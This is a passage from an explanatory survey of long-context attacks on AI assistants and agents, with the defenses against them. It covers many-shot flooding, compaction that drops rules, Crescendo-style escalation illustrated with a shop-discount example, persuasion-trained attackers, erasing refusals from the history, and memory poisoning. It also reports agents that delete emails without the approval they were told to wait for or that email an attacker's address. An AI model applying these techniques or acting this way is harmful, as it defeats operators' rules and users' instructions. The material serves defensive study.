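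Rules in the system instructions may also lose influence as the text grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared safety instructions in the system prompt with defenses that adjust the model's internal activity at every token. The instructions were competitive at short lengths. At longer lengths, models with the instructions resisted attacks less well than models with no safety instructions, while the internal defenses remained effective. Only someone who can modify how the model runs can use those defenses, which excludes most businesses that rent a model through an API.

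Safeguards can weaken in long conversations even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

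That statement is important because it comes from a provider with access to real conversations, but it includes no measurements and doesn't identify the cause. Length alone might be responsible, or the model might be adapting to what the person has said. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI ran these tests internally on deliberately difficult cases and didn't publish the remaining failure rates.

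Several current models accept a million tokens, but evidence about their behavior becomes scarce well before that length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that models with windows of more than a million tokens already performed much worse at around 100,000. Their refusal rates changed unpredictably, and some models refused more often as the text grew. More refusals don't necessarily mean better safety, because a model may also refuse when it has lost track of its task.

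There seems to be no published test from 2026 of flooding attacks at a full million tokens. Cost is one obstacle. For *Lost in Context Compaction*, a study of lost instructions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent about $800 on one experiment with GPT-5.4-mini at 220,000 tokens, and considered tests on models with million-token windows too expensive.

### How trimming and summarizing remove the rules

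Suppose the shop's application allows 7,000 tokens for the transcript. The system instructions take up 600 tokens, and each turn adds 400. The transcript is full after 16 turns (600 + 16 × 400 = 7,000). The next turn brings it to 7,400, so the application has to remove something. If it drops the oldest text first, it removes the system instructions, and the remaining 6,800 tokens fit.

The conversation then continues normally, except that the model no longer has the refund rule. An attacker can get the same effect without waiting 17 turns by pasting in 6,000 tokens after two ordinary turns, when the transcript holds 1,400.

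The shop can prevent this by pinning the system instructions so that they are never removed. That leaves 6,400 tokens for the conversation, enough for 16 turns. On the 17th turn, the application drops the first turn and keeps the instructions. Without system instructions, 17 turns would fit, so pinning them leaves room for one fewer turn.

Many applications summarize old turns instead of deleting them, which engineers call compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects an agent's rules. In each test, an AI agent (a model that can use tools) received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It worked on other tasks until its history was summarized, and then received a request that would break the rule.

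None of the seven models tested broke the rule while it was in full view. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of tests on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Each rate comes from only 27 runs per model, but the summaries support the explanation that models broke the rule because compaction had dropped it. In the five models whose summaries were judged by an independent model, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary didn't. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in an unsummarized history, though at 5,900 tokens that history was fairly short.

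The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of tests when working from its own summaries but in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries may therefore weaken its safeguards even if it keeps the same main model.

Chen found that the loss mostly affects rules specific to one organization. Compaction raised violations of rules such as spending limits by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not revealing personal data. Models learn the general norms in training and often refuse to break them without a reminder, whereas the shop's refund limit appears only in the text. Standard safety tests focus on general harms, so they could easily miss this.

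Compaction can also remove users' own instructions. Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, reported in February 2026 that an assistant had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, instructing the agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

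Across a larger set of tests, the summarizing methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Some of the test conversations were artificial, since the researchers had joined many separate chats to make them long enough, but no method kept more than 28.6% of real constraints from software projects. Summaries written to help an agent finish its task naturally favor details about the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

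An attacker can exploit this by planting text in a document that tells the summarizer to leave out the rules. Chen's standard version of this attack had an average violation rate of 28%, compared with 30% for ordinary compaction. Some models were more vulnerable to it, and trying several wordings made it much more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke a rule under the standard attack, but did so in 65% of tests with the most effective wording. Signing a summary to prove where it came from wouldn't prevent this attack, because the application's own summarizer wrote it.

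### What the defenses cost

Length limits are the simplest defense. In the illustration of the power law, a limit that leaves room for only 16 examples keeps the probability of a harmful reply at 8%. The limit has to apply to the whole transcript, because otherwise an attacker can spread the examples over several messages. A length limit would do little against the early weak point that Kim and colleagues found at 512 to 1,024 tokens. A strict limit is practical for a shop, whose customers rarely need to paste in 20 pages, but not for a service that reviews contracts.

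Summarizing while the history is still short involves a similar trade-off. In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' test sets, summaries kept about 90% of instructions at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000. But an application that summarizes earlier has to do so more often, and Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Neither study measured which effect would be greater over a whole session.

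A separate safety classifier can screen long inputs, but like the model it protects, it can become less reliable as inputs get longer. *LongGuard* (2026) hid unsafe content in harmless text and tested 15 classifiers. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of the unsafe content in inputs of about 250 tokens, 14% at 4,000 tokens and almost none at 32,000. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B declined less, from 84% to 69%. A vendor's accuracy figure for short messages is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on long documents.

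A long input can be split into pieces and each piece screened separately. A 32,000-token document takes 128 checks at 250 tokens per piece. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%, of harmless documents of that length. At 0.1% per piece, it will still flag about 12%. Splitting also hides any meaning that depends on several pieces together. It makes more sense to inspect a document more closely when a piece is flagged than to reject it automatically.

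Restating the rules near the end of the transcript takes little compute and can be very effective. When Anil and colleagues placed warnings before and after an attack with 205 examples, its success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Examples of refusals at the beginning reduced it only to 54%. The researchers didn't measure how often the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests, so the effect on the model's usefulness is unknown.

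*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one example of a refusal at the end instead. This adds the same number of tokens however many examples the attacker uses. But the prompts in its tests averaged only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, so the results don't show whether one example would still be enough in a very long context.

A reminder only partly makes up for a rule that a summary has dropped. In the inbox experiment, unauthorized deletions fell from 30% to 13% of sessions when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction to wait. The remaining deletions may have happened because the summary still described deletion as the next step. An application that restates rules must also store them outside the summary, which is a simple form of pinning.

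Pinning worked best in Chen's tests. The application kept each rule outside the summarized text and put it back word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, including under the standard attacks. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in an unsummarized history, so pinning did not appear to make them too cautious.

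The application's choice of which text to pin matters. Many frameworks already protect the system instructions, and Chen found no loss when the rule was in them. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it came from stored memory. For example, the agent-training method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt in full but replaces most later messages with a summary, so a rule the user adds halfway through survives only if the summary includes it.

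Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to close this gap with a small model that reads each user message, copies any lasting instructions to a separate list and adds the list to the summary. It preserved more than 90% of instructions in all three main test settings. In a two-choice test of whether the main model followed them, accuracy rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Processing 100,000 tokens of history took at most 13 seconds. On a public service, though, the user may be the attacker, and the list would also preserve instructions meant to weaken the shop's rules. The application should therefore label the list as user text and keep it separate from the system instructions.

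Pinning guarantees only that the model receives the rule. Chen still got agents to break pinned rules in 17% of tests by adding a recent message disguised as an operator update. Telling the model that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules reduced the rate to 10%, but the model still can't verify who wrote the message. The shop can avoid this problem for its refund limit by enforcing the limit in the payment software, which rejects any larger refund even if the model has agreed to it.

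## Recognising gradual escalation and rapport building

Neither pinning the rules nor storing the history on the server stops gradual escalation. Its best-known form is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). A Crescendo conversation starts with a general question about a subject. Each later message refers to the model's replies and moves a little closer to the forbidden result.

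Crescendo worked on the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama available in early 2024. Russinovich and colleagues also built a tool that automates the whole conversation, so an attacker needs neither patience nor skill. They describe jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Crescendo does this by making each request look like a small addition to something the model has already done.

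### The pattern in a harmless example

Suppose the shop lets its assistant give discounts of up to 10%, and anything larger needs a manager's approval. A customer wants 30%.

| Turn | What the customer asks | What the assistant does | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the shop ever makes exceptions after delivery problems | Explains that managers sometimes do | Nothing unusual |
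| 2 | What a generous exception might look like | Gives 30% off as an example | The figure is above the assistant's limit and doesn't come from the shop's rules |
| 3 | Whether two late parcels would count as a serious problem | Agrees that they would | The customer applies the example to herself, and the assistant doesn't check the delivery records |
| 4 | For a draft of the message a manager would send in such a case | Writes it and includes the 30% | The assistant writes on behalf of someone with more authority |
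| 5 | For the discount in that message | Issues a code for 30% | The only support for the discount is text that the assistant wrote |

Only the fifth message asks for something the rules forbid, and even that looks routine to someone who doesn't know where the 30% came from. A reviewer can trace the figure back through the transcript to the assistant's own example in turn 2, whereas a genuinely approved figure would come from a rule, a database record or a manager.

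Honest customers show some of the same signs. Someone with two late parcels might well ask the first three questions, so those turns justify a closer look at what follows, but not a refusal. The draft in turn 4 is harder to explain innocently, because a customer has little use for a fake message from a manager.

Real attacks don't always look harmless right up to the end. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained a small model to carry out attacks of up to five turns. They then had a safety classifier label each of the attacker's messages as safe, controversial or unsafe without seeing the rest of the conversation. These are the results for successful attacks:

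| Target model | First message safe | First message unsafe | Fifth message safe | Fifth message unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87% | 2% | 20% | 46% |

A filter that reads one message at a time could therefore catch many attacks at the last step, but it would miss a large share of the attacks on gpt-oss-20b. That model was more sensitive to early signs of harm, and the attacks that succeeded against it used more cautious wording.

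The messages in successful attacks also didn't move steadily closer in meaning to the forbidden request. He and colleagues measured this with a similarity score, where higher means closer. Between the first and fifth turns, the score that three quarters of messages exceeded rose from 0.40 to 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 0.40 to 0.32 on gpt-oss-20b. A reviewer who waits for the conversation to drift visibly toward a forbidden subject may therefore respond too late.

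### Four techniques that people call "building trust"

People often describe every slow attack as building trust with the model. The phrase covers four techniques that work in different ways.

In social psychology, the foot-in-the-door technique means getting someone to agree to a small request so that they are more likely to agree to a larger one. In the shop, the customer gets the assistant to agree that two late parcels are a serious problem before she mentions money. If this technique explains her success, stating the same facts without first getting that agreement should work less well.

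A customer who wants a discount might praise the assistant, mention her years of loyalty or talk about her difficult week, none of which brings the conversation closer to the discount. If rapport is why the assistant grants it, these turns should make the assistant more likely to grant the same request, and more of them should probably raise the likelihood further.

An attacker can also reuse the model's own words. The customer doesn't have to argue for 30% because she can point out that the assistant mentioned it first. Her last message can be short and free of suspicious terms. This tactic doesn't require rapport, and it may not require the assistant to have agreed to anything, since the figure began as an example.

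Reframing starts after a refusal. The customer asks for 30%, the assistant says no, and she asks again, this time for a sample reply to use in staff training. She has learned which wording fails, but she hasn't gained any agreement or goodwill.

A single conversation can combine all four, as the shop example nearly does. A defender still has reason to separate them, because they can need different defences. Requiring a source for every figure, for example, would stop the customer from reusing the assistant's words but wouldn't do much against flattery.

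Human terms such as "rapport building" describe the attacker's method. A high success rate for flattery would show that flattery changes what a model writes, but not that the model has come to trust anyone or feels bound by an earlier agreement.

### Does an attacker need time to build rapport?

*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on a large scale. The researchers gave a small attacker model a list of 40 persuasion techniques, including storytelling, appeals to logic, affirmation and foot in the door. At each turn, the attacker analyzed the target's last reply, chose a technique and wrote a message. The target received only the message. The researchers trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior, and allowed it five turns per conversation.

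They tested the attack on four open models from 2024, using 543 harmful requests on each. An automated classifier judged the replies. Averaged over the test sets, the attack succeeded 87.3% of the time, usually very early.

| Target model | Succeeded by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | Average turn of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 78% | 80% | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 90% | 93% | 1.28 |
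| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 80% | 81% | 1.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 91% | 94% | 1.37 |

Most of these successes came in the first turn, so they couldn't have depended on rapport from earlier turns. They were in effect one-shot attacks with persuasive wording. Nearly all the rest came in the second turn, which leaves little time to build trust.

However, the training rewarded speed. The attacker's reward for a success was divided by the turn number, so a success in the first turn was worth five times as much as one in the fifth. During training, the first success moved one to three turns earlier. When Feng and colleagues removed this weighting in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, successes came later and the overall success rate fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.4%. The early successes show that these four models could be broken without a long build-up, but not how well a patient attacker would do.

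The attacker built by He and colleagues started from the same small model and attacked two of the same targets, but its reward had no bonus for speed. Its conversations averaged 3.18 turns. The comparison is rough because the third target, gpt-oss-20b, was harder to break, but it suggests that the length of an attack depends partly on what the attacker is trained to do.

Which techniques worked is also evidence against rapport as the main cause. Feng and colleagues calculated how often each technique succeeded when the attacker used it in a conversation where the attack had not yet succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, appeals to logic worked 53% of the time and storytelling 38%, compared with 2% for appeals to shared values and 0% for affirmation. On Gemma-2-9B, storytelling worked 47% of the time. Techniques based on commitments or relationships, including foot in the door, accounted for 7.8% of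 successes on Mistral-7B and at most 2.5% on each of the other models.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two other models checked a sample of 2,000 messages from the trained attacker and agreed that 85.7% of them used the technique the attacker had named.

These percentages still don't measure how vulnerable each model is to each technique, because the attacker chose when to use each one. It never tried reciprocity or appeals to loyalty. Its training favored whatever worked quickly, so it could have eliminated a technique that needs four friendly turns, even if that technique was effective. The attacker also used its later-turn techniques on harder requests, because the easy ones had already succeeded.

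Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose an experiment to solve it. Researchers would stop many conversations at comparable points, assign the next technique at random and have a separate model write the message. Differences in success would then reflect the technique rather than the attacker's preferences. The "psychological profiles" that Feng and colleagues suggest for the four models, such as a "rationalist" Llama, remain conjecture until someone runs such an experiment, as they say.

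Explicit persuasion may not add much either. In the same tests, an earlier attack called TROJail averaged 86.2%, about one point less. Its developers also trained it by reinforcement learning over whole conversations, but gave it no list of persuasion techniques.

### Which turns carry the effect

Defenders want to know which turns of a multi-turn attack matter. He et al. tested this by removing earlier turns one at a time. After each removal, they had the target model answer the attacker's unchanged final message again and checked whether the reply was still harmful.

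Removing one earlier turn from a successful attack made the final reply safe in 47.1% of cases. He et al. call these turns attack-critical. The attack still succeeded in the other 52.9%, so about half of the earlier turns could be dropped, at least one at a time.

The shop example shows how the test can mislead in both directions. The assistant mentions 30% in turn 2 and again in the draft in turn 4. If a tester removes either turn, the figure remains in the transcript and the attack may still work, so both turns could count as redundant even though the attack needs at least one of them. In her last message, the customer asks for "the discount in that message". Without turn 4, the assistant may not know what she means, so that turn could count as critical even if it did nothing to persuade the assistant.

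He and colleagues therefore present the test as an approximation, not a measurement of cause. They also note that removing a turn may itself affect the result, because the short notice they put in its place makes the conversation unlike those the model normally receives. Using the test's results to reward individual turns produced a stronger attacker, with average success rising from 72.4% to 77.5% and conversations becoming slightly shorter on average. This shows that the results contain useful information about the turns, though it can't confirm the result for any particular turn.

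In the same test on failed attacks, removing a turn made no difference 94.1% of the time but turned failure into success the other 5.9%, so something in those turns had been protecting the model. An early refusal could have this effect because it stays in the transcript, and later replies may stay consistent with it.

How much a refusal helps seems to depend on the model. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. Many failed attacks had become explicit too early, while others had drifted toward harmless subjects after the target responded with safety warnings. This suggests that the shop's assistant should decline in turn 2 to suggest a figure above its limit, rather than wait for the request in turn 5. Declining to give an example also inconveniences an honest customer less than withdrawing a promised discount.

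### What changes inside the model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and other Microsoft researchers studied how earlier turns affect the internal activity of two models, Llama-3-8B and a version of it hardened with "circuit breakers". Circuit-breaker training changes how a model represents harmful content so that it fails to produce it. The method had worked well against one-shot attacks, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo attempts on the hardened model still succeeded, according to an automated judge.

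The judge's verdicts on what counted as a success didn't always match the researchers', so for the detailed analysis they carried out five attacks by hand and checked the results themselves.

Probes trained only on single-turn exchanges learned to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by the model's internal activity as it processed each token. They were more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind.

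The researchers then ran the final, harmful reply from each attack through the model repeatedly, first with only the message that had prompted it, then with one more of the preceding turns each time. The reply stayed the same, so any change in the probe's output had to come from the added history.

As the conversation history grew, the probes classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, adding just one earlier turn sharply reduced the share. With the full conversation included, the model's activity resembled that of harmless replies more than harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the forbidden content, the activity for the same reply moved back toward that of the harmful examples.

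Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that gradual escalation may work because no single message is explicitly harmful, so the model's internal state stays close to its state in harmless conversations and never triggers a refusal. On their account, the transcript contains everything the model needs to produce the forbidden content by the last turn. This would also explain why defenses trained on single messages do poorly against this approach.

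A second experiment bears on why reusing the model's words works. The researchers put the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into one user message. The probe results were almost identical and the models generally still complied, so the assistant label on the earlier replies made almost no difference for these two models.

This result is some evidence against the idea that a model complies mainly because it treats earlier replies as its own commitments. If it did, moving the replies into a user message should have weakened the attack. The result fits better with the simpler idea that the words matter wherever they appear. But Wei and colleagues' comparison suggested the opposite on three of four models. The pasted replies also kept the model's own style, which Ye and colleagues found can matter more than the role label. Rewording the replies before pasting them in would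 be a better test.

The probes were trained on single-turn exchanges, and a long conversation may produce activity unlike anything in their training. A "harmless" verdict could then mean only that the activity differs from the training examples. The sample is also small, with five conversations and two closely related models from 2024.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the internal activity changes with the history. To show that the change causes the model to comply, researchers would have to alter the activity directly, as G. and Lindsey did in their prefill experiments, and see whether the refusal returns.

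Probes like these also don't measure trust or a change of character. A support assistant might gradually shift from representing the shop to acting as the customer's accomplice, while a probe for dangerous content still classifies each reply as harmless. Detecting this drift would require a separate measure of the role the model is playing. As with these probes, it would be unclear whether the change it detected helped the attack succeed or resulted from its success.

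### After a first success

*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when an attacker keeps going after succeeding once. It tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each conversation opened with one of 320 harmful requests, disguised by one of four existing single-turn attacks.

When the opening attack succeeded, the researchers asked related follow-up questions, such as requests for more detail or further evidence. On average across the models, 53–65% of these succeeded, depending on the opening attack. Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 10–18% of the follow-ups, while Mistral-7B did so for 59–93%.

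They also asked ten unrelated, undisguised harmful questions after each opening request, whether or not the opening attack had worked. On average, 20% to 29% of these questions succeeded. The attacker also used them to get answers to a further 9% to 12% of the requests on which the opening attack had failed.

In about one case in ten, an unrelated question succeeded even though the opening attack had failed, so an early success cannot be the only reason later requests succeed. The disguised opening message stays in the transcript either way and may continue to influence the model. Some weakly protected models might also have answered the question in a fresh conversation, so a defender needs to test that before attributing the answer to the earlier turn.

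Longer conversations raise the same difficulty. On Llama 2's 7B and 13B versions, fewer than 4% of unrelated questions succeeded in the second turn. But Yang and colleagues found that once a model had answered one, further questions in turns three to five succeeded between 67% and 80% of the time. Each harmful answer may make the next one more likely, much as forged examples do in many-shot jailbreaking. The few conversations that got past the second turn may instead have had unusually effective opening messages, and the figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

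Either way, a success in one turn is a strong warning about later turns. If the shop's assistant has issued one unauthorized code, someone should review the rest of that conversation, including requests unrelated to discounts. The application also shouldn't continue with the code still in the transcript, because the customer can point to it as a precedent.

### After a refusal

Reframing can be hard to recognize because an attacker may be able to delete the refusal. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack in which, when a message fails to bring the target closer to a harmful reply, the attacker removes that exchange from the history it sends to the target. The attacker keeps a short note of what it tried and why it failed, then tries something else. An API customer can do this when the client holds the conversation history.

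On six models from 2024, the method generally did better than three established multi-turn attacks with the same number of queries. Novikova and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the method removed, and attribute most of the gain to the attacker's memory of its failures. The target receives no record of the failed attempts, so only the attacker learns from them. This separates reframing from rapport more clearly than most experiments do.

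They also scored each reply for how much forbidden content it exposed. The score worked as a rough threshold but was a poor guide to how close the attack was to succeeding. A reviewer who expects risk to rise steadily with each turn could therefore miss an attack whose scores stay level until it succeeds.

The transcript of such an attack contains no refusals, and every remaining reply in it is genuine. The evidence is in the request log, where several conversations begin with the same messages and then diverge. A web-chat user can create a similar pattern if the site lets people edit an earlier message and continue from there. Honest customers do this to fix typos, such as a wrong order number, so a reviewer has to compare the versions. A series of new justifications for the same 30% discount deserves attention. The shop can make this comparison only if its log keeps the abandoned versions.

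## Protecting memory that lasts between conversations

Every attack described so far works through the transcript of a single conversation. An attacker who plants a note in persistent memory, however, needs to reach the assistant only once, because the assistant treats the note as prior knowledge in later conversations.

### How a false note reaches a later conversation

Developers build memory in many ways, but Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe all of them with two operations. They number an agent's sessions and write Mₜ for the contents of memory after session t. When a session ends, the write operation U updates the memory:

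Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The symbol τₜ stands for the record of the session: the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the results and the final reply. U may copy text, extract facts from it or merge it with older notes. When the user makes a new request xₜ, the retrieval operation ρ selects notes to go with it:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The application then puts the selected notes, cₜ, in front of the request. Some systems pick the notes most similar to the request, some have a separate model choose, and others load all the notes. Neither formula requires the system to track who wrote the text.

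Suppose a customer has a personal assistant with an empty memory. On Monday she asks it to compare kettles, and one of the web pages it reads claims that she prefers Brand X, though she has never said so. On Wednesday she asks about a dentist's appointment, and the following Monday she asks which kettle to buy. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example with drinks.

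| Step | What happens | Where a check could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, reading | The page's claim enters the session record τ₁ | Scan the page for claims about the user |
| Monday, writing | U stores "The user prefers Brand X kettles" in M₁ | Refuse to save facts about her that she didn't state, or ask her first |
| Wednesday | ρ doesn't select the note, which stays in memory | Show her the stored notes and their sources |
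| Next Monday, retrieval | ρ selects the note because she is asking about kettles | Leave out notes that came from web pages, or mark them |
| Next Monday, reply | The assistant recommends Brand X | Tell her which note the recommendation relies on |

A malicious page can plant a note in an assistant's memory without telling the assistant to save anything. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents come to write a note. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to save something, follow a standing rule in its system instructions to save whatever seems useful, save a summary when a conversation grows too long, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. The standing rule can lead an agent to save a plain false statement, which a filter that looks for commands will miss because it contains none.

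### Why a planted note is harder to undo than a forged turn

An attacker who forges turns usually takes part in the conversation, but a note planted in memory harms someone else in a later one. When several people share one memory, as hospital staff might, a note planted through one person's session can mislead a colleague.

The note also no longer shows its source. On Monday the page's text arrived labeled as a tool result, but after U turned it into a sentence about the user's preferences, it looked like something she had said herself. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored notes came from.

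The note remains after the chat is closed and the transcript is gone. Deleting the note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it creates a new session record, from which U can write the same claim again. Yang and colleagues observed this even though their software left retrieved notes out of the record it saved. In the memory system A-MEM, later copies were involved in 63% of the sessions in which a carefully tuned attack was retrieved from memory.

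### Written, retrieved and acted on

An attack on memory has to succeed at three stages, and a high success rate at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Readers can't tell from a measure's name which stage it covers. In MemoryDojo, "retrieval success" means that the planted content was retrieved from memory, whereas Dash and colleagues use the same term for a note that changed the agent's behavior.

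MemoryDojo compares five memory systems. Its main test strings together ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 93 sequences. An attacker's text appears once, in a tool result during the first session, and the agent then carries on with its work. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model:

| Memory system | Written to memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on after tuning the attack |
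|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, so the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti keeps whole episodes but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking sequence, it stored the attack word for word, but the facts it returned didn't include the attack. Mem0 stored less because a model first extracts facts from the session and drops some of the rest.

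For the last column, another model repeatedly rewrote the attack using a description of the memory system and the results of practice runs. On Letta, the agent recalled the rewritten text only slightly more often, but it obeyed the text in 64% of the tasks where it recalled it, up from 24%. A defender who tests only with a crude attack could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 attack cases against two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The attacks got a note into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time, and the agent later acted on 17% of those notes. For HERMES, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

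Two design choices probably explain much of that difference. HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw, and it loads its stored notes into the system instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent decides to search its memory. The difference was largest for false facts that contained no instruction, which entered HERMES's memory 65% of the time and OpenClaw's 8%.

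Pulipaka and colleagues tested six recent models with a reusable attack hidden in documents such as news articles and legal filings. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. Notes meant to change how an agent uses its tools were harder to plant, particularly in Sonnet, which saved 6.5% of them.

Whether a false note was retrieved depended mostly on the subject of the later conversation. A separate model that chose relevant notes retrieved it 90–98% of the time when the user asked about a related subject, and 3–18% otherwise. When a note about tool use was in the model's context and the task was related, the note changed the agent's actions in 60–89% of tests.

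The full attack, from document to changed behavior, succeeded on related subjects 41% to 74% of the time for preferences and beliefs and 3% to 66% of the time for tool use. On unrelated subjects, it never succeeded more than 5% of the time. The kettle note would be almost harmless on Wednesday, when the subject is unrelated, but quite likely to work the following Monday, when it is related. A tester who plants a note and then asks random questions will therefore miss most of the cases where the attack works.

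### When a stored instruction seems harmless

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) examined the last stage more closely. In the first session, a user asked an agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. One document it found contained a false rule to copy outgoing email to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

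Of the 29 hosted models and versions tested, seven sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so in some runs. Three others looked safe at first:

| Model | Attacker's address in memory | Sent to attacker when asked for a draft | Sent to attacker when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
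| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

These models sent almost no email in the first test because the user had asked only for a draft and hadn't supplied any content. Leong then gave them the content and asked them to send the email, and the last column shows the results. A stored instruction that has no effect in one test may still take effect in a task that gives the model an opportunity to follow it.

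Counting memory writes can also mislead, so testers have to read the stored text. GPT-5.6 Luna called its save tool in all ten runs but never stored the attacker's address, and some of the records other models saved were warnings about the false rule. The setup also favored the attacker, since the user explicitly asked the agent to save what it found and the tools were simulated. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often real attacks would succeed.

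### What the 95% figure measured

In 2025, Dong and colleagues published MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user poisons a memory that all users share, only by sending messages. They reported that it planted its notes more than 95% of the time and changed later answers more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that these rates depended on the memory being nearly empty.

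A January 2026 retest of the attack used an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker tried to make it return one patient's data when staff asked about another. The agent's memory was empty in the first test, but in the others it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question.

| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per question | Wrong patient, GPT-4o-mini | Wrong patient, Llama-3.1-8B |
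|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the memory started empty, the attacker's entries were the only ones to retrieve. Six genuine entries displaced most of the planted ones on GPT-4o-mini. Llama still accepted nearly all the planted entries but followed the genuine examples instead. Retrieving more entries per question made the attack effective again, because it allowed in entries less similar to the question. Sending four attack messages instead of two made little difference.

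Sunil and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that the attack would be very hard to carry out against a hospital system with millions of records. They used one pair of patients and two older models, and their agent retrieved entries by counting the character edits needed to turn one text into another. That method favors entries that look like the question, and the attacker's entries contained a second patient number.

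In later tests, Yang and colleagues loaded an average of 48 harmless conversations into memory before starting longer task sequences. The attack was weaker but could still work. Letta, which had been among the easiest systems to exploit, no longer acted on it. With Memora, the agent acted on it in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the sequences. The second figure better reflects the risk to someone who uses the same assistant for months.

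The total number of genuine notes also matters less than how many are about the same subject as the false one. The customer's assistant could hold thousands of notes about other things, and the false one might still be the only note about kettles. Attackers can improve their chances by wording a note like the questions they expect. Pulipaka and colleagues did this by having a model rewrite each note to resemble those questions more closely.

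### Cases in deployed products

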